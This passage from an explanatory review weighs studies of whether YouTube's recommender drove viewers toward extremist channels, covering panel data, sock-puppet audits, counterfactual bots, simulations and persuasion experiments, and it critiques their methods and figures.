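Under this definition, a single click is enough, so a person who watched one extremist video by accident and hated it would count. But someone who already subscribed to one extremist channel and then found another would not, and neither would someone who moved from one alternative channel to the next, as Cain did when he went from Crowder to similar hosts.

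The answer also depends on how researchers label channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had classed Molyneux as alt-lite, but the list that Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used labeled his channel extremist. Because every video inherits its channel's label, the self-help video that Cain remembers from late 2014 would have counted on that list as a step straight to an extremist channel. The study could not have recorded anyone repeating that step, because YouTube had removed Molyneux's channel a few weeks before data collection began.

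The researchers found that 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, including from search engines and social media, compared with about 42% for mainstream news videos. In 9% of extremist video views, people opened the video right after visiting an alternative social network such as Gab or 4chan.

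The recommender did give people more of what they were already watching, but it seems to have done less to lead them from other videos to extremist ones. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 41% were for other extremist videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or nonpolitical videos.

Hostile sexism was the best predictor of who watched extremist channels. Most participants had answered questions about it in 2018, such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. The researchers' model predicted that a person with the lowest score would spend about five seconds a week on these channels, and one with the highest score 51 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model accounted for hostile sexism, which was closely correlated with it.

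YouTube had been recommending videos to these people for years by 2018, so its recommendations may have helped shape the sexist views measured that year. Someone who had gone through what Cain did in 2016, and kept the views he took up, would have scored high on sexism in 2018 and then appeared in 2020 as a subscriber who needed no recommendations. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results do not show that YouTube never had a radicalization problem. They also call their estimate of rabbit-hole events a lower bound. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers, so it missed everything people watched on their phones.

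A rate this low can still involve a lot of people. In a sample of 1,181, the 1.0% who followed a recommendation to an extremist channel comes to about 12 people. The United States has roughly 258 million adults, and 1% of them would be about 2.6 million. This is a rough estimate that Chen, Nyhan and colleagues did not publish. With only 12 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.5 to 4.6 million, and the weighting adds more uncertainty. Most of those people presumably watched a video and moved on, but if one in a thousand reacted as Cain did to Molyneux, that would be 2,600 people in less than half a year.

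### Sock puppets with a history

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, tried to answer the objection to anonymous audits by training 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, 30 seconds per video, then collected the recommendations on its homepage and followed a trail of up to 20 "up next" videos. The researchers posted their results in March 2022 and published a revised version in 2023 as *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Both versions report the same number of videos watched, but they give quite different impressions.

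The researchers measured each video's politics by looking at who shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

Here R and L are the numbers of well-known right-wing and left-wing accounts that the people who shared the video followed. The slant runs from −1 to +1. If they followed 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, it would be +0.8.

In the 2022 version, the average slant moved from +0.78 to +0.83 along the recommendation trail for the most right-wing sock puppets, and from −0.80 to −0.86 for the most left-wing ones. The researchers described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". In the 2023 version, the shifts were smaller, from +0.77 to +0.79 and from −0.75 to −0.79, and the researchers said there was no meaningful increase in extremity. The later description fits both sets of numbers better, because even the largest shift, 0.06, is only 3% of the scale's length.

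The slant score is also a poor measure of the kind of change Cain went through, because it measures how partisan a video's audience is. A routine Republican campaign speech and a white nationalist lecture could both score close to +1 if only conservatives shared them, so the score would barely change when a viewer moved from one to the other.

For the 2023 version, the researchers checked the trails against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, none of which they had used in training. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined somewhat. About 36% of sock puppets came across at least one of the channels, including 40% of the most right-wing group and 32% of the centrists. The 36% is much higher than the 2.5% partly because small chances add up over many steps. For example, a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33% chance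 of at least one encounter.

The lists of "problematic" channels include white identitarian and QAnon channels, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, so a Joe Rogan interview would count. Because the sock puppets always followed recommendations, the 36% figure applies to viewers who never choose videos for themselves. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how real users respond to recommendations.

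Ledwich and Zaitsev later repeated their work with personalized recommendations. Haroon and colleagues summarize the result as "moderate filter bubbles", which is close to their own finding. Much of the earlier disagreement disappeared once both teams used trained sock puppets.

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues ran a smaller but more realistic audit between December 13, 2022 and January 3, 2023 (*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, 2023). They gave 360 bots their own Google accounts and ran them on real phones. Each bot watched 30 videos from one political category, then 30 from another. Finally, it watched whichever video was at the top of its homepage, and repeated this 30 times. In this last stage, recommendations tended to move back toward the center.

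The pull away from the far right was especially strong. A bot with a far-right history had to watch only two far-left videos, on average, before far-left recommendations outnumbered far-right ones. The reverse took 29 far-right videos. This seems to conflict with Haroon and colleagues, who found signs of a bias toward the right, but the two teams tested different periods and measured politics differently. Ibrahim and colleagues also counted late-night talk shows as "left", so some of the leftward pull they found may just be YouTube recommending popular comedy clips.

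All of these audits treat a viewer's YouTube history as the main information the recommender uses, but Google also collects data on people's visits to other websites. For *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had 100 sock puppets visit news articles before returning to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar in wording to known false claims in Chrome, which allowed the tracking, but not in Brave, a browser that blocks trackers.

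The increase was 0.0134 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and a video debunking a claim could score as high as one promoting it. The results are preliminary, and the researchers have not yet measured political slant. If the effect holds up, the panel studies' distinction between the recommender and outside influences would be less clear, because reading Infowars could change what YouTube recommends later.

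### Extremes without a rabbit hole

Most of this research concerns the United States. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues audited YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. From January 17 to April 10, they ran more than 12,000 sessions with no viewing history. In each, a sock puppet opened a random video from the news section and let autoplay choose four more.

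Among politicians and others with a clear party affiliation, the far left received 444,116 recommendations and the far right 150,927. The center, moderate left and moderate right together received fewer than 1,500. The exact totals are doubtful because the researchers applied these labels only to YouTube-native creators, and their other figures imply that this whole group received only about 300,000 recommendations. But the smaller samples in their statistical models are just as lopsided, so the pattern is probably real.

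A viewer in these sessions would have seen politicians from the far left and far right from the first step, which researchers looking only for escalation would miss. This exposure grew only slightly over the next four steps.

"Extreme" also means something different in this study, where the most prominent far-left figure was Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a major candidate in the election. Seeing a candidate's videos during a campaign is very different from being led to white nationalism. Mélenchon and Florian Philippot, a prominent far-right politician, both had their own YouTube channels, while only two centrist channels were among the 1,000 most recommended sources. Moderate politicians may have appeared mostly on television channels, which the researchers counted separately. Figeac and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the imbalance comes from the recommender and how much from what politicians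 chose to upload.

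## Does the recommender cause extreme viewing or change minds?

If YouTube recommends a far-right video to a man and he watches it, the recommender caused him to watch it only if he would not have found it anyway, for example by searching. Audits can't settle this because sock puppets have no tastes of their own, and panel studies can't because the people in them have been getting recommendations all along. Whether the video changes his opinions is a separate question.

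### An audience that already existed

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, argued that far-right videos found viewers because many people already wanted something like them and existing media did not provide it. YouTube made that demand easy to meet, because one person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour and fans can pay the host directly through live-chat messages and monthly donations. Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from donations before he deleted his account. Unemployment and isolation increase demand by making people more receptive to far-right ideas and giving them more time to watch. In this account, the recommender mainly helps people find what they already want.

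Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing channels. Views of alt-lite and alt-right videos rose from 2013 to 2016, then fell steeply from mid-2017, even though these channels were uploading more videos. The fall began about a year and a half before YouTube said it would recommend less borderline content. Conservative channels such as Crowder's kept growing or held steady. The researchers suggested that many conservatives had watched the far right because it was for a while the closest thing on YouTube to what they wanted, and that they left once more mainstream conservatives arrived.

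The decline shows that more far-right videos do not automatically bring more viewers. But it is weak evidence of what caused the earlier rise, during which Cain moved to the right. Munger and Phillips accept that the recommender may have played a large role, and that changes to it before 2019 may have hurt far-right channels. That is plausible, since Reinforce probably came into use in 2017 or 2018.

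Horta Ribeiro (2019) replied to an early draft in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. He pointed out that YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed alt-right channels, so some of the apparent decline could be due to missing data. His main objection was that existing demand does not explain why people who commented on milder channels later moved to more extreme ones. He thought YouTube had drawn new people into fringe ideas, as well as serving people who already held them.

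Viewing data cannot easily settle this question, because almost anything a person watches can count as evidence that he wanted it. Cain was out of work and isolated in 2014, so he fits Munger and Phillips's description of a likely viewer. But he was a liberal looking for self-help, and nothing in the record suggests that he wanted to hear about race and IQ. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that the effect of such circumstances is difficult to separate from the persuasive effect of the videos.

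### The amplification paradox

By 2022, audits and panel studies seemed to contradict each other. In audits, some sock puppets that followed recommendations got increasingly partisan videos, but in panel studies, real people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West used a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

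They created 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender chose 20 suggestions for a viewer based on what the ten users with the most similar histories had watched.

When new users picked from the suggestions at random, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For users who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. When users instead favored videos they liked, those who started in the center rarely saw or chose extreme videos.

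For example, suppose 3 of the 20 suggestions are far-right and a viewer likes each of the other 17 ten times as much. A sock puppet choosing at random picks a far-right video 15% of the time. If the viewer's chance of picking a video is proportional to how much he likes it, he picks a far-right one 3 ÷ (3 + 170), or 1.7%, of the time. The recommender learns from what people watch, so his choices give it less basis for suggesting far-right videos to similar viewers.

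The researchers also compared what users watched with the recommender to what they would have picked from the whole catalog according to their tastes. On average, users watched less far-left and far-right material with the recommender. This could explain why real fans of extreme channels rely on subscriptions and links from other sites.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues likened the simulation to an "existence proof", because it shows one way the findings could fit together but not that YouTube works this way. They reported results for only one set of parameters, in which far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalog. The paradox may also be smaller than it seemed, because Haroon and colleagues later concluded that their sock puppets had seen no meaningful increase in extremity. Most importantly for Cain's case, the simulated users' tastes never change. The model can explain why most people ignore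 far-right recommendations, but it can't show whether a recommendation could give someone a new taste for far-right videos.

### Bots that copy real viewers

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's influence from real viewers' choices. They used 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, from Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen tracked between October 2021 and December 2022. In 32 of the histories, the news videos were almost all centrist. The other 93 included a lot of far-right news, a pattern found in only 1.12% of eligible histories.

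For each viewing history, four bots logged in to Google accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the 60 videos the person had actually watched next. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always played the top sidebar video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

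The researchers gave every channel a partisanship score. Zero was the average, and anything above about +0.16 counted as far right. They then calculated:

preference = person's score − bot's score

Suppose a person's last 60 videos average +0.20 and the bot following the sidebar averages +0.12. The preference is the difference, +0.08, so the person watched videos that were more partisan than those the recommender would have served. If the bot had averaged +0.25, the preference would be −0.05, and following the recommendations would have led the person further right than they actually went.

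On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they copied. The gap was largest when bots followed homepage recommendations. It was small for centrist viewing histories and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60 watched. It was also larger when someone had just watched several far-right videos in a row, which suggests that people who binge on such videos keep going because they want more of them, rather than because the recommender overreacts to what they just watched.

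A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots began with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast and the homepage took longer. The bots were programmed to switch, but a person trying to leave the far right has to keep ignoring the far-right videos that remain on the homepage.

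This is probably the best evidence on what YouTube's recommender does to established viewers, but "preference" is a misleading name for the gap. The person's real history included videos that YouTube had recommended, and earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. The experiment compares a normal mix of choices and recommendations with recommendations alone, so it does not show what the person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

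It is also unsurprising that recommendations were more moderate than the habits of people who watch a lot of far-right videos, because a recommender that suggested only popular music would produce the same result. The centrist histories are more relevant to whether YouTube creates new extremists, but there were only 32 of them. If the recommender led one centrist in a hundred to the far right, a random sample of 32 would have only about a 28% chance of including any such person.

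None of the histories represents a newcomer, as Cain was in 2014. At his 2016 rate, Cain would have watched sixty videos in less than six days. The experiment ran in early 2023, after YouTube had changed the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their findings apply only to the period after 2019, because nobody outside YouTube can recreate the earlier system.

### Do recommendations change opinions?

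In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations polarize viewers. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a website that resembled YouTube and showed real YouTube videos.

In three of the experiments, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned about a week later to watch a video on the same subject. The site then offered them four more. Some got a "3/1" mix, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. Others got a balanced "2/2" mix. People watched up to five videos and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

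The 3/1 mix led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than the 2/2 mix did, and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. It also affected how long some moderates watched. In one experiment, those who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer, and in another, those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

Opinions moved much less. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. In two experiments they found none. In the third, one of two on the minimum wage, the 3/1 mix made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The larger shift is what would result if one in five people moved one step on every five-point question. The claim of "no detectable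 polarizing effects" in the paper's abstract is therefore slightly too strong, but the other minimum-wage experiment did not reproduce these shifts.

The fourth experiment simulated a rabbit hole. The researchers showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates did shift modestly toward whichever side the videos took, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

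These results are good evidence that a short run of one-sided recommendations does not polarize most people. But 23 minutes is much shorter than two years, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of susceptible people. If one person in a thousand moved all the way from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.001, far too little for them to detect. They also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so they did not test the kind of material that changed Cain's views.

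*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that found a clearer effect on how people feel about their political opponents. In the experiment, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

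On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility, although the margins of error for both nearly include zero. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but the researchers found no such difference after the experiment.

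Liu and colleagues also measured feelings toward the other party and found no consistent effect. The X experiment lasted longer, used people's own feeds and targeted hostility, while the YouTube experiments changed which side of a policy debate people heard. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ. In any case, feeling two degrees colder toward the other party is a much smaller change than adopting a new ideology.

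Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. They switched it on for some people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for some who had been using the algorithmic one. According to a summary by Nature Asia, people who switched to the algorithm adopted more conservative policy priorities, while switching it off had little effect on views. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

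This asymmetry is a problem for any study that starts with established users. The science news site Scimex noted that earlier experiments, which only switched algorithms off, could not detect whether early exposure had already shaped people's views. Early exposure could also have shaped the views of the people whose viewing histories Hosseinmardi and colleagues used. But Gauthier and colleagues studied X in 2023, so their results show that this can happen but don't establish that it happened to YouTube viewers in 2014.

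### People who became more extreme

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) looked for people whose views had become more extreme and examined what they had watched. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained records of their YouTube viewing for the year between. The surveys asked whether people would support an organization that fought for their beliefs on issues such as abortion or immigration even if it broke the law or used violence. "More extreme" meant more willing to support such methods, whether for left-wing or right-wing causes.

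The researchers compared 52 people who had become much more extreme with 286 whose views they classed as unchanged. The videos the 52 watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language expressing grievance. The gap was wider for the channels this group watched especially heavily, whose new videos contained 39.8% more angry language than those of other channels. But about 70% of these channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, compared with 34% of the others. Much of the gap in angry language could simply be a difference between news and entertainment.

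The two groups also differ less than their labels suggest. A rise of 1.4 points on the seven-point scale counted as no change, while a rise of 1.5 counted as becoming more extreme. Each person answered questions about two issues, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more. Choosing the larger rise makes random variation in answers look like radicalization. The average rise was 0.47 points by this method, but only 0.06 to 0.13 on any single issue.

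Between the first and last quarters of the year, exposure to angry language fell by about 30% among the 52 and rose by 11% in the unchanged group. One might expect the 52 to watch more angry videos over time if those videos were steadily radicalizing them. Chandio and Nithyanand write that the more extreme group's exposure stayed higher all year. But if both groups spread their viewing evenly over the year, the published percentages imply that it had fallen below the unchanged group's by the last quarter. Early exposure could still have had a delayed effect, which two surveys a year apart would not reveal.

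The researchers also asked whether creators lead their audiences or follow them. They tested whether changes in the language of new videos helped predict what people watched a few days later, beyond what past viewing already predicted, and then ran the same test in reverse. In the more extreme group, changes in creators' language about anger, power and outsiders helped predict later viewing. The reverse was true only for anger, which could mean that angry creators and angry viewers encourage each other.

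Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production is the dominant force in this group, but the evidence is thin. In the unchanged group, the only significant results ran the other way, from viewers to creators, so each direction had three significant results across the two groups. The researchers ran 24 tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each, which makes chance findings more likely. News events could also produce the pattern. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for instance, creators could post angry videos at once and viewers could watch similar ones over the following days, without either influencing the other.

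The data also don't include recommendations, so even if angry videos did make some of the 52 more extreme, the recommender's role is unknown.
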